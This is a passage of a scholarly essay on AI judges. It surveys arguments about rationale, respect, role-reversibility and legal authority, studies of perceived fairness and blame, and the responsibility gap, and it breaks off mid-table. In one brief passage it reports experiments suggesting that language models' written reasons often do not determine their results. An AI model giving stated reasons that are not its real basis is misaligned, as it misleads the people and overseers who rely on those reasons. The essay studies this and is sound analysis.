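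If the machine passes even this stricter version, Volokh finds it hard to see how anyone could keep being persuaded by its judgments and still call it bad at judging. The legal scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen had made such an objection in 2014, arguing that a machine can't really follow rules because it doesn't share the way of life that gives rules their meaning. Volokh replies with two imaginary judges. Judge Hal's programmers gave it the legal rules and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. Volokh would appoint Robby if experts found its opinions more faithful to the rules than Hal's.

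### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, would reject Robby even if it wrote exactly what a good human judge would have written. He borrows a Martian from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The Martian knows enough physics to predict, from the movements of particles, which ink marks a judge's printer will make. He then adds a "syntax monster", which predicts the judgment letter by letter from patterns in everything people have written, including the papers in the case.

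Suppose a country appoints the monster as a judge, and it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the monster can truthfully answer only that certain characters tend to follow certain others. That may explain why the words appeared, but it offers no justification for taking Tom's money, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave. Tom could do the same if a human judge's only explanation for ruling against him was that she had missed lunch.

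The argument depends on the idea of a rationale: the reasons that are meant to justify a decision, as distinct from the causes that produced it. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Judges should decide cases on the basis of a rationale.
2. AI systems that learn from data produce their decisions from correlations.
3. A correlation is not the kind of thing that could justify a legal decision.
4. Therefore, these systems decide without a rationale, even when the result is correct and an excellent opinion comes with it.

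Unlike Searle's Chinese room argument, this one applies even if the monster understands every word it writes, and even if it is conscious. Relying on correlations is also fine in other jobs. If the monster replaced an economist who forecasts markets, nobody would lose anything, because economists rely on correlations too.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies to Volokh that a machine's ruling doesn't rest on the opinion attached to it. An onlooker could write a good defence of a ruling that somebody else had made by astrology. The basis of a ruling matters because many disputes have several defensible results, none of which is uniquely right beforehand. A result becomes right partly because it came from a fair process, and he thinks people can defend weighing reasons in a way that they can't defend astrology. A Virginia judge who settled a custody dispute by flipping a coin lost his job, even though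 a careful judge might have reached the same result.

#### Do human judges do any better?

The standard for having a rationale is very low. A ruling needs only some normative element in its basis, such as a rule, a precedent or a value. A judge who mechanically applies a speed limit meets the standard, and so does a tyrant who rules by whim. Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers this a strength because human legal systems can easily meet the standard, though he grants that one could imagine a system that didn't. But this also makes the loss harder to assess. If a tyrant meets the standard and a perfectly accurate machine doesn't, having a rationale can't be most of what litigants want from a court.

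One objection is that human judges' written reasons may not be their real ones either. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy seems to have influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their explanations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges had no rationale, that would count against them too, without making the machines any more acceptable. This reply is weak when a society has to choose between the two, since a defect they share is no reason to prefer either.

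A better reply for him would be that sympathy for a remorseful defendant is a reason, though not a lawful reason to acquit. Those judges had a rationale but left it out of their opinions, perhaps without noticing. They therefore meet his standard but fail a more demanding one, that the published reasons should be the real ones. The losing side needs the second standard more, because a lawyer can't appeal against a reason that nobody wrote down.

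Juries trouble him more, because a jury gives no reasons and its members may vote for conviction on different grounds. He suggests that juries only find facts, for which correlations may be good enough, or that each juror at least has a private rationale. He isn't sure either answer works, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

#### Does the argument reach today's models?

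Ebrahimi Afrouzi says it covers all past and future AI that learns from data. He thinks people are speaking metaphorically when they say such a system decides, because it only predicts what humans would regard as the right decision. His example is a program that removes hate speech by predicting which posts a human moderator would flag. The description also fits D'Amato's scoring machine and a risk score like COMPAS.

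It fits recent language models less well. Developers now train them partly by rewarding correct answers to difficult problems, whether or not a human would have answered the same way, and the models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Suppose a model writes that the mother reasonably believed her son was in serious danger, that the statute excuses people in that position, and that she therefore owes nothing. If the result depends on that passage, correlations explain how the model produced the words, but the danger to her son also explains why she won. We can explain a human judge's decision in the same two ways, by the activity of neurons and by the judge's reasons.

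Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the comparison. He holds that human reasoning can't be reduced to events in the brain, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to events in a circuit. Many philosophers agree with him about the brain, but his claim is hard to reconcile with his statement that he assumes nothing about how brains work. It also leaves open why reasoning couldn't be a higher-level feature of a network too.

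Researchers can test whether a model's result depends on its stated reasons, and the experiments with hidden hints suggest that it often doesn't. The argument is therefore strong against a system that reaches a result and then writes an opinion to fit it. If a system's stated reasons do determine its result, the argument needs a further premise about why those reasons don't count.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection doesn't seem to apply to programs with hand-written rules, because he accepts mechanical rule-following as a rationale. A logic program, for example, fines a driver because a rule requires anyone driving above 50 to pay. Yet he includes automated payment orders among the practices he condemns. If the software issues an order because the law requires one when a debtor hasn't objected, it is hard to see what is missing by his own standard.

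### Somebody to bear the weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka focuses more on whether a person makes a ruling their own than on where it comes from. She argues that when a court sends a woman to prison for life, it owes her "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as moral agents, whatever they have done. This respect requires a person to take on the decision while appreciating what it will do to her particular life, which Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. Without that, the prisoner would lose something even if every expert agreed with the sentence, so the point is not to have someone to blame for mistakes.

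In her view, an AI system can't bear this weight because it has no self-awareness or emotions and doesn't share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible. She adds that statistical systems judge people as members of groups, for example by their postcode or what their parents did, when each person deserves to be judged on their own case. That complaint is fair when applied to a risk score, but much less fair when applied to a language model that has read the mother's statement and the hospital's letter. Human judges also generalise from people they have seen before.

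Susienka believes that delegation also harms those who delegate. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her has to consider whether the law is right. Citizens who hand such decisions to machines may lose the habit of asking whether their laws are right, and may eventually stop feeling responsible for their society's punishments.

But many human judges don't provide what Susienka describes. A magistrate with forty cases before lunch may never look up from the file. She would presumably criticise that magistrate too, since she thinks a life-changing decision should not leave anyone unmoved. It follows that a human judge isn't enough, because the defendant is owed real attention and an overloaded court may have very little to give.

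Slow and inconsistent courts also fail to respect people. A man who spends a year in jail waiting for a trial, and is then acquitted, has lost a year because the state didn't try him sooner. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances, and one gets three years and the other five because they had different judges, the one who got five has a serious complaint. An AI judge that heard cases within a week and treated like cases alike would spare people both wrongs.

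Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that backlogs come from underfunding, which is a political choice, so nobody has to choose between delay and AI judges. He is right that governments could hire more judges, but until they do, the man in jail has only the options the government has provided. An argument against AI judges is more convincing when it includes a realistic way to shorten his wait.

Susienka concedes that AI might sometimes be the best option overall. She also wouldn't stop people from choosing an AI judge, for instance if their country's courts have a history of bias against people like them. Allowing that choice fits her argument about the person judged, who may give up a form of respect owed to them. It fits her argument about the deciders less well, because a defendant's consent doesn't keep judges and citizens in practice at judging.

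### Changing places

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment under the same law. People deciding someone's fate then do so with the thought "there but for the grace of god", and a verdict becomes something a community does to itself. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror in a speeding trial probably drives, and may one day have to rush a child to hospital. An AI judge can't go to prison, so they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants.

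Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say in a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that their objection would hold for some kinds of judgment even if machines produced better results by every measure.

Real courts only partly meet the ideal that a judge and the person judged could change places. A citizen who decides deportation cases will almost certainly never face deportation, and a sixty-year-old judge won't be tried as a juvenile. Either those courts already lack something important, or the ability to change places is a matter of degree.

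Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a more general reply, although he opposes AI judges on other grounds. He regards a judge's ability to change places with the person judged as a means to other ends, which a society with machine judges might achieve in another way. For example, human judges who were above the law might be careless with people unlike themselves. If testing could show that a machine was equally careful with everyone, its lack of a personal stake might not matter.

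That addresses the quality of the judgments better than it addresses self-rule. Elsewhere Ebrahimi Afrouzi points out that colonial judges didn't belong to the communities they judged, so belonging can't be necessary for the ability to judge. This is true, but colonial judges also illustrate the democratic worry. Even if a colonial judge was learned, fair and usually right, the people in his court still had reason to want judges of their own. A machine that an elected parliament had appointed and could remove would be in a better position, but it would still be an outsider.

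Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that changing places makes mercy easier, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. An AI judge could shorten a sentence because the prisoner was old, ill or sorry, so their claim must be that this wouldn't be mercy, perhaps because the machine wouldn't have been moved by the prisoner's situation. The difference may not matter to a prisoner who is released early. If it mattered to lawmakers, they could let a machine calculate the ordinary sentence and leave every request for leniency to people, though this would cost more.

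### Learning to see people

Some losses would not show up in any single ruling. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (Van Grunsven, 2026) starts from the observation that people constantly see one another as beings with inner lives that matter. They do this easily with their own children but fail to do it with whole groups of strangers. Many people, for instance, saw nonspeaking autistic people as having little inner life until communication devices helped correct the mistake. Van Grunsven adopts the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea that people can get better at this kind of seeing but never perfect it.

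Law is one way societies improve. Modern legal systems developed partly out of revulsion at judicial torture, and laws such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 established who had to count in public life. Courts contribute to this when a judge meets someone who doesn't fit the category the law has put them in.

Van Grunsven fears that AI would interfere with this. Judges would meet fewer people face to face, law schools would spend their time on software instead of judgment, and legislators would write laws in terms that a machine can measure. People whom society overlooks might also stop expecting anything from the law. In 1990, disabled protesters left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol to demand a law against discrimination. Van Grunsven doubts that people would make such demands if they expected an automated system to decide new cases by extrapolating from old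 rulings.

The history of the Americans with Disabilities Act is also the best evidence against trusting human perception. In the ten years after Congress passed it, employers won 92 per cent of the court cases about it. Van Grunsven reports this figure and accepts that judges' discretion can undo moral progress, but she argues that AI wouldn't help, because a system trained on those cases would repeat their results. That is likely for a system built to predict judges' decisions. A language model that applied the words of the act might have given disabled workers more protection than the judges did, and researchers could test this on the old cases.

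Some of her other worries also concern systems that need everything expressed in numbers, which language models don't. The worry about losing face-to-face hearings still applies, but how serious it is depends on how much a country automates. Judges would probably still know how to look at a defendant long after they stopped handling parking fines. Van Grunsven leans towards pessimism, but she suggests that AI might serve as a sparring partner for judges by pointing out the kinds of people they tend to misjudge.

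### Would a machine's ruling be law?

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, raises the possibility that a machine's ruling is not law in the full sense. He borrows his terms from the philosopher David Chalmers, who separated the "easy" problems of explaining what the mind does from the "hard" problem of explaining why there is experience at all. Avery counts bias, errors and secrecy as easy problems of AI in law because people can describe what fixing them would involve, even though the fixes may take decades. His hard problem is whether law made by a machine can have the authority of law made by people, even if the texts are identical.

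He groups the reasons for doubt into two kinds. The first is that law consists of people giving reasons to one another. If a woman contests a fine in small claims court, a machine could process her statement and apply the rules perfectly, but she would not get what the hearing seemed to offer, a responsible person who would listen to her and stand behind the answer. The second is that judging requires a first-person point of view, which allows someone to accept a reason as their own, take blame for it and change their mind.

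Avery also ran an experiment in which people read the same court ruling on the use of a public park but were told either that the court had worked alone, that it had used AI for research, or that it had merely approved a ruling AI had researched and drafted. Readers gave the ruling the least moral authority when AI had drafted it, but using AI only for research also reduced its authority somewhat.

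To explain why such reactions might matter, Avery describes two apples that look and taste the same, but only one strikes you as food. He suggests that part of being an apple is producing that response, so the other may not be an apple. But an apple doesn't change when someone loses their appetite on hearing that it came from a laboratory. A similar survey in 1900 might have found that people gave less authority to rulings by women, and nobody would now conclude that those rulings weren't law. The experiment shows that readers care who wrote a ruling, but it can't show whether they are right to care. Avery also acknowledges that such studies are few and mostly small surveys.

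Legal positivists hold that a law's validity depends on its source and not on its moral merit. On their view, if parliament authorises an AI judge and the judge follows the procedure, the driver owes the fine. Avery replies that this explains why the ruling is valid but not why people should regard it as legitimate. The distinction is a good one, but it makes the hard problem look smaller, because whether people have reason to respect an AI court depends largely on who set it up, how accurate it is, and whether they can challenge it. Those are easy problems in Avery's sense. The remaining hard problem is the wish for a person who listens and takes responsibility, which is close to Susienka's argument.

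### A right to a human decision

If these arguments succeed, they cover very different numbers of cases.

| What would be missing | Where this rules out an AI judge | What a human would have to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A rationale | Every legal ruling by a system that learns from data, even over ten shillings | Decide the case afresh |
| Somebody who bears the weight | Decisions with very high stakes for a person's liberty, health or relationships | Take on the decision as their own |
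| A judge who could change places | Some areas, above all criminal trials | Judge while living under the same law |
| Practice in seeing people | No particular case; the harm grows as courts automate more | Keep meeting the people they judge |
| Full legal authority | Possibly all law, including statutes | Unclear, since even AI research lowered a ruling's standing in the experiment |

Only the arguments about rationale and legal authority would rule out letting a machine decide a £500 dispute over a second-hand car. The argument about rationale is doubtful for systems whose reasons determine their decisions, and the one about legal authority is unproven. Both sides in such a dispute mainly want a fair answer soon, and a human judge might cost more than the car. The other arguments become stronger as the stakes rise, and are most convincing when a court sends somebody to prison, because a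 criminal sentence also condemns the person.

Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones. She cites the philosopher John Tasioulas, who has defended such a right as part of a view of ethics in which procedures matter as well as outcomes. She also cites *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), in which the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines the idea at length and argues against a general right. He finds that none of the usual justifications support one, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

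Huq's alternative would suit people who mainly object to error or bias. It would not help someone who accepts that the machine is accurate but still wants a person to decide. The two rights are compatible, and a defendant could reasonably want both a human judge and a well-tested program to catch the judge's mistakes.

Europe already has a limited version of the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, which makes exceptions for decisions that the law authorises. A stronger version for courts would have to define what counts as a human decision, and a judge's signature alone shouldn't be enough. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise automated systems can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a machine they only partly control. At a minimum, the judge would need to read the case, hear the parties if they wish to be heard, and have the time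 and authority to reach a different result from the machine's.

The right would also need rules about who can give it up. A criminal defendant could give it up, but the prosecution shouldn't be able to do that for him. In a civil case, one party may want a human judge while the other wants a quick decision. The American Arbitration Association requires both sides to agree before its AI arbitrator takes a case, and a court could require the same whenever the stakes were high.

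For smaller cases, a legislature might let the machine decide first and guarantee a human judge on appeal. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that every loser would then appeal, which would make the machine pointless. But when little money is at stake, most losers probably wouldn't appeal, just as most drivers caught by speed cameras find it cheaper to pay the ticket than to fight it. The right to a human judge may still be worth having even if people rarely use it, provided that appealing is easy.

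A human decision also has to be available in time. If a man in jail can have a machine's decision tomorrow or a human's in eighteen months, he will probably take the machine's, but that won't show that he thinks a human judge is unimportant. A legislature that creates a right to a human judge will have to pay for enough judges to honour it.

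## Do people see machine judgments as fair, and whom do they blame?

A legislature that has to pay for human judges will want to know whether the public cares if a person or a machine decides. Courts have an interest too, since research on procedural justice suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. People may be less likely to obey a court that seems unfair, even if its rulings are good.

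### John Smith's day in court

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how Americans react to an AI judge. In September 2020, 1,710 people, recruited to resemble the national population, each read one of three stories in which a 25-year-old man loses his legal case. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on its lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he asks for a light sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery.

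The researchers randomly varied three details: whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to retrace, like a flowchart, or too complex to describe simply. The story presented both decision-makers as highly competent. In a hearing before the algorithm, John talked to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

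| Change to the story | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is understandable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The gap in ratings between human and machine judges is clear but modest. In the second experiment, who decided and whether there was a hearing together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. In the first, the kind of case affected ratings far more than the kind of judge did. When a human decided, people rated the sentencing procedure 1.4 points fairer than the camera arbitration, perhaps because the retailer's terms had forced John into arbitration.

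People rated an AI judge that offered a hearing and an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. They rated it less fair than a human judge who offered both, because these features helped human judges at least as much as they helped the AI. If a traffic court now decides on paper and gives no explanation, the mother who sped to hospital might find an AI judge that heard her story and explained its decision just as fair.

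Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in the gap across their three stories, which included inspecting a camera lens and judging a man's guilt. But their estimates are imprecise, and the gap in sentencing could be twice the gap in the camera case without the experiment detecting it. Fujita and Watamura examined the effect of the type of case more directly in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, which covers two studies with 1,384 and 596 people in Japan. They report that preferences for AI or human adjudicators vary systematically with the content of the dispute, as well as with the respondent's personality.

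The American participants also estimated how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had been able to make his case. Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness accounted for more of the gap than doubts about understanding or voice. This is surprising because participants had read that the algorithm was very accurate, which many evidently didn't believe. Chen and colleagues infer that good evidence of accuracy might eventually shrink the gap. That may be right, but the analysis was exploratory, and someone who simply dislikes the idea of a robot judge will probably rate its accuracy low too.

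### Rules and empathy

Empathy did matter in a Swiss experiment. In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) asked 793 university students whether it would be permissible for AI to decide cases in criminal courts. The experiment contrasted two ideals. Mechanical objectivity means applying rules impersonally, so that similar cases get similar results whoever is involved. Empathic understanding means sharing what another person feels and wants, which helps a decision-maker see what is unusual about that person's case. Schenk gives the example of a parking ticket for being three minutes late because you were helping a friend look for her keys. Mechanical objectivity favours issuing the ticket, while empathic understanding favours cancelling it.

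Both ideals affected the students' answers. The effect of empathy varied between students, and those who most valued contact and solidarity with other people were especially sceptical of AI judges because they can't empathise. An average rating for the public can therefore hide disagreement between people who want different things from a court.

These results conflict less with the American ones than they seem to, because the questions differ. A person can think that a procedure treated John fairly and still think that a country shouldn't allow it. Students also aren't typical of the public. Schenk chose them partly because graduates are more likely to end up in positions of power, which is a good reason to study them but makes them a poor guide to what defendants think.

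### A human at the end of the process

The easiest way to close the gap is to add a person. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study by the researchers who ran the John Smith experiments and two others. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say.

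The hybrid removed the fairness gap, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partially among Black liberals. An earlier version of the study, summarised for a seminar by ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, found that Black participants also saw robot courts as less fair than human ones, but by a smaller margin than white participants did. Black participants may expect less from human judges, and so see less harm in replacing them with a machine and less benefit in having a human sign off on its work, but the experiments don't establish this.

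If the public is equally satisfied by a judge who studies the file for an hour and one who glances at it for ten seconds, a court can win acceptance for its software without careful review, and public opinion will put no pressure on it to do better. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. This is worrying because nearly all the rules on AI in court rely on a human making the final decision.

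The result also shows the limits of using perceived fairness to decide whether a procedure is fair. A defendant gains nothing from a judge who approves a mistaken recommendation without reading it, yet observers rate this procedure as highly as an ordinary trial. Such ratings are good evidence of what people will accept and what they expect a court to provide, but they don't establish whether the court is giving people what they are owed.

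In Avery's experiment on the ruling about a public park, however, readers gave less moral authority to a ruling that AI had drafted and a court had merely approved. This finding and the earlier one may both be true, since the earlier one concerns the fairness of a procedure and this one concerns the authority of the resulting ruling. Citing only one can make the public seem either relaxed about AI or hostile to it.

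### Readers and litigants

These participants spent a few minutes reading about someone else's case, and none had a case of their own before a court. Some didn't read carefully. In the John Smith experiments, about a fifth of participants couldn't correctly recall whether John had had a hearing, so the measured effect of hearings is probably smaller than the true effect.

Real litigants know things that readers of the stories don't, such as whether the smudge was there when the parcel arrived, and they have to wait and pay. The stories didn't mention delay, though many people would presumably accept a process rated half a point less fair if it gave them a much quicker decision. John also lost in every version, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people who won their case would mind a machine judge.

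Participants also read a description of the judge's competence. The bail story described the algorithm as predicting "to a very high degree of accuracy", but a real court could not credibly tell a defendant this without evidence that the defendant's lawyer could challenge. The algorithm of 2020 was also a statistical program, and most participants had never argued with a language model. People who now do so every week may find an AI hearing either more natural or more obviously hollow.

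The Nation (2026) takes the second view, arguing that robot judges can't reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. In the experiments, a hearing before the algorithm did raise its ratings, which seems to contradict this, but the raters had only read about John's hearing. To find out how people in John's position feel, researchers would have to ask people whose own cases an AI system had decided, and preferably also check how many of them appealed or refused to pay.

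### Who gets the blame?

Blame is harder to ask about because "responsible" can mean many things. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, distinguished eight meanings. They took real defendants from the Florida data on COMPAS and showed each participant eight cases, half involving a human and half an AI program. In one study, with 200 people, the human or program advised a judge, who always followed the advice. In the other, with 194 people, the human or program made the bail decision. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements about the adviser or decider.

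| Sense of responsibility | What the statement claims | Human and AI deciders compared |
|---|---|---|
| Task, authority, skill, obligation | It is their job; they are in charge; they are able to do it; they should see that it gets done | People assign more to the human |
| Answerability | They should justify the decision | No significant difference |
| Cause | Their decision led to the outcome | Similar |
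| Blame | They deserve blame for a bad outcome | Similar |
| Praise | They deserve praise for a good outcome | People praise the human more, by 0.46 points |
| Liability | They should compensate those harmed | Similar |

The pattern for advisers was much the same, except that people praised humans and machines about equally and expected slightly more justification from humans.

The main finding, that people blame AI and human judges similarly, needs context. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all the senses of responsibility, so participants were mostly reluctant to blame anybody. The statements also concerned only the adviser or decider, so participants were not asked to divide blame between the program, its maker and the court that bought it, as people would have to in a real scandal. The sample was young, and nearly 60 per cent were liberal, compared with about a third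 of Americans.

People demanded most strongly that humans and machines alike justify their decisions. They also attributed more responsibility in every sense, and especially more blame, to a human or program that released a defendant than to one that kept the defendant in jail. A court that chose its software to avoid criticism would therefore have a reason to choose a program that jails too many people.

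#### Punishing something that can't suffer

It is strange to say that a program should compensate its victims when it owns nothing. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) examined this kind of inconsistency with 3,315 Americans, who read about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Yet they thought the machines were barely aware of their actions (0.54, against 1.92 for the humans).

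They also disagreed, on a five-point scale centred on zero, that punishing a machine would satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay damages. Reform was the only purpose they thought punishment might serve (+0.55), since a machine could learn from its mistakes. A smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

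At least some participants who wanted to punish the machine seem to have meant "punish" in its ordinary sense, rather than as a loose way of saying "fix". Those who believed in deterrence or retribution wanted more punishment. If participants had only meant "fix", those most convinced that a machine could learn from punishment should have been keenest to punish it, but the two were unrelated. Participants also wanted to punish those connected with the machine who might be liable under existing law, such as its manufacturer.

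#### Guilty minds

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, such as an intention to do harm or knowledge of the risk. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people attribute such states to robots. Its 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The story varied in whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether people became ill or heavy rain prevented the harm.

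People judged the action equally wrong whoever Jarvis was, and were about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the employee did. To test whether they meant this literally, the researchers offered weaker wordings, such as "knew" in quotation marks or "had information". Participants didn't prefer these for the robot, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people literally attribute knowledge to robots. But someone who thinks that, for a robot, knowing something just means having the information would give the same answers, so the test can't show how rich a mind people attribute to the robot.

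When the pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and less than a robot whose pollution had harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who can answer for the harm. But the difference in blame between the two robots was only just significant in the scenario where the robot knew the risk, and not significant where it didn't.

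Stuart and Kneer describe an experiment by Hong and Williams that is closer to a court setting than the potato-field scenario. In it, a human or an AI system used racist assumptions to decide on a prisoner's parole. Participants held the human and the AI system equally responsible and blamed them equally.

A court could benefit if people who blamed its machine blamed the court less. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart tested for such a shift with 347 people and three versions of a robot called Jarvis. The simplest had no concept of pollution or human health. The second had both concepts and could reason about what people think, and the third also had something like emotions. People blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and the emotion-like states made no difference. They also judged the company that used the robot less reckless, and its conduct less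 wrong, when the robot was more sophisticated.

Kneer and Stuart say that blame moves from the company to the machine. Their measure of the company's blame changed in that direction, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The change could also reflect how careful the company was. A company that entrusts its fields to a robot with no concept of pollution is more careless than one that chooses a robot with a better grasp of the danger, so it deserves a harsher judgment whatever people think of the robot. Similarly, a court that replaced a crude risk score with a capable language model could fairly claim credit for taking more care. To show that blame had moved, an experiment would have to keep the court's care constant and change only how much of a mind the machine seemed to have.

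## Who would be morally responsible for an AI judge's decisions?

Surveys show whom people want to blame, but that person may not deserve the blame. Suppose a court uses an AI judge for burglary trials, and the AI sentences a warehouse worker called Owen to three years in prison. A neighbour had picked him out, and a shoeprint matched his boots. But the file also held hundreds of pages of bus company records. One page, which neither lawyer had noticed, was a photograph of Owen on a bus across the city at the time of the burglary. The AI judge processed every page but convicted him without mentioning the photograph. Fourteen months later, the police catch the real burglar.

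Everyone who built or ran the system had followed good practice. The developer tested it on thousands of old cases and published its error rate, which was lower than human judges'. The ministry paid independent experts to audit it before buying it, and the legislature authorised it after a public debate. A human judge checked the written reasons and every cited case, as the court's rules required, and signed the decision.

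A human judge who had studied the photograph and convicted Owen anyway, without mentioning it, would have deserved blame. Does anyone deserve blame in this case, where the judge was an AI?

### Four kinds of responsibility

Four meanings of "responsible" matter most in Owen's case. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such meanings using categories from H. L. A. Hart.

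*Causal responsibility* is the easiest to establish. Something is a cause of an event if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the event but would not have been enough without it. By this test, the neighbour, the developer, the ministry, the judge who signed and the AI system all helped cause Owen's imprisonment.

On Porter and colleagues' account, a person who helped to cause a harm is *blameworthy* only if she could in practice have chosen not to (the control condition), could reasonably have foreseen the result (the knowledge condition), and fell short of a duty or a standard of care.

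*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision and to face consequences for it, and it doesn't always require blame. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. He also warns that an institution may account well to one group and badly to another. The World Bank, for example, answers much more to the governments that authorise it than to the people its decisions affect. A justice ministry could likewise report thoroughly to parliament on its AI judge's error rate and never explain anything to Owen.

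*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Someone can be liable without being morally to blame, so a law that made somebody pay Owen would not settle who had wronged him.

The table applies the two conditions that matter most for blame to each candidate.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knew that the system would convict some innocent people, but not which ones | Chose the training and the tests, but couldn't steer a particular verdict |
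| Ministry | Knew the published error rate | Could limit the system, withdraw it or never buy it |
| Supervising judge | Knew what the written reasons contained, but not what they left out | Could refuse to sign, but saw no reason to |
| Legislature | Knew that any court makes mistakes | Could forbid AI judges or set conditions for their use |
| AI judge | Had processed the photograph | Produced the verdict, but perhaps couldn't choose in the sense that blame requires |

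The developer, the ministry and the legislature knew about the general risk and controlled the general policy. The supervising judge could have stopped this conviction but didn't know anything was wrong with it. Only the AI system had access to the photograph, and it may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

The conclusion that nobody is to blame also depends heavily on the assumption that everybody followed good practice. If the people involved met every duty they had, it follows almost by definition that none is blameworthy. Real cases will rarely be so clear-cut. Somebody might say that a rule telling the judge to check only the written reasons was a bad one, and that whoever wrote it should have known better. It's worth asking who decided what counted as good practice before concluding that nobody is to blame for a machine's mistake.

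### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) gave this problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. She is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes; otherwise, the manufacturer is.

A machine that learns in use upsets this arrangement because nobody can specify in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself, using what it has learned from the ground it has crossed. If it falls into a hole, the technician can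 say that she gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't close.

A fixed copy of an AI judge would not learn from the cases it decided, but its developers still couldn't read what training had put into the network. If the AI judge had ignored photographs in bus records because of a hand-written rule, a particular person would have written that rule, and Owen could ask why.

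In 2007 Robert Sparrow used the problem to argue against autonomous weapons. He held that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought nobody could be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, because its programmer can't foresee whom it will kill, its commander can't control its choice of target, and punishing the weapon is pointless since it can't suffer. The principle seems to suit criminal courts at least as well, since a court imprisons people deliberately. But it is too strong if it requires somebody to *blame* for every mistake. Misleading evidence sometimes leads careful soldiers to kill the wrong person and careful juries to convict an innocent one. A more plausible principle would require somebody to answer for each death or conviction, whether or not they were at fault.

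In 2016, John Danaher argued that machines could create a "retribution gap". People want to see somebody punished after a harm, but as machines cause more of the harm, people will more often find that nobody deserves punishment. They may then punish a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. Owen's case is awkward for this argument because the public relies on courts to direct its anger at the right person, and here the court directed it at Owen. If people now demand that some official go to prison for that, they risk punishing the wrong person again.

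The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | In Owen's case |
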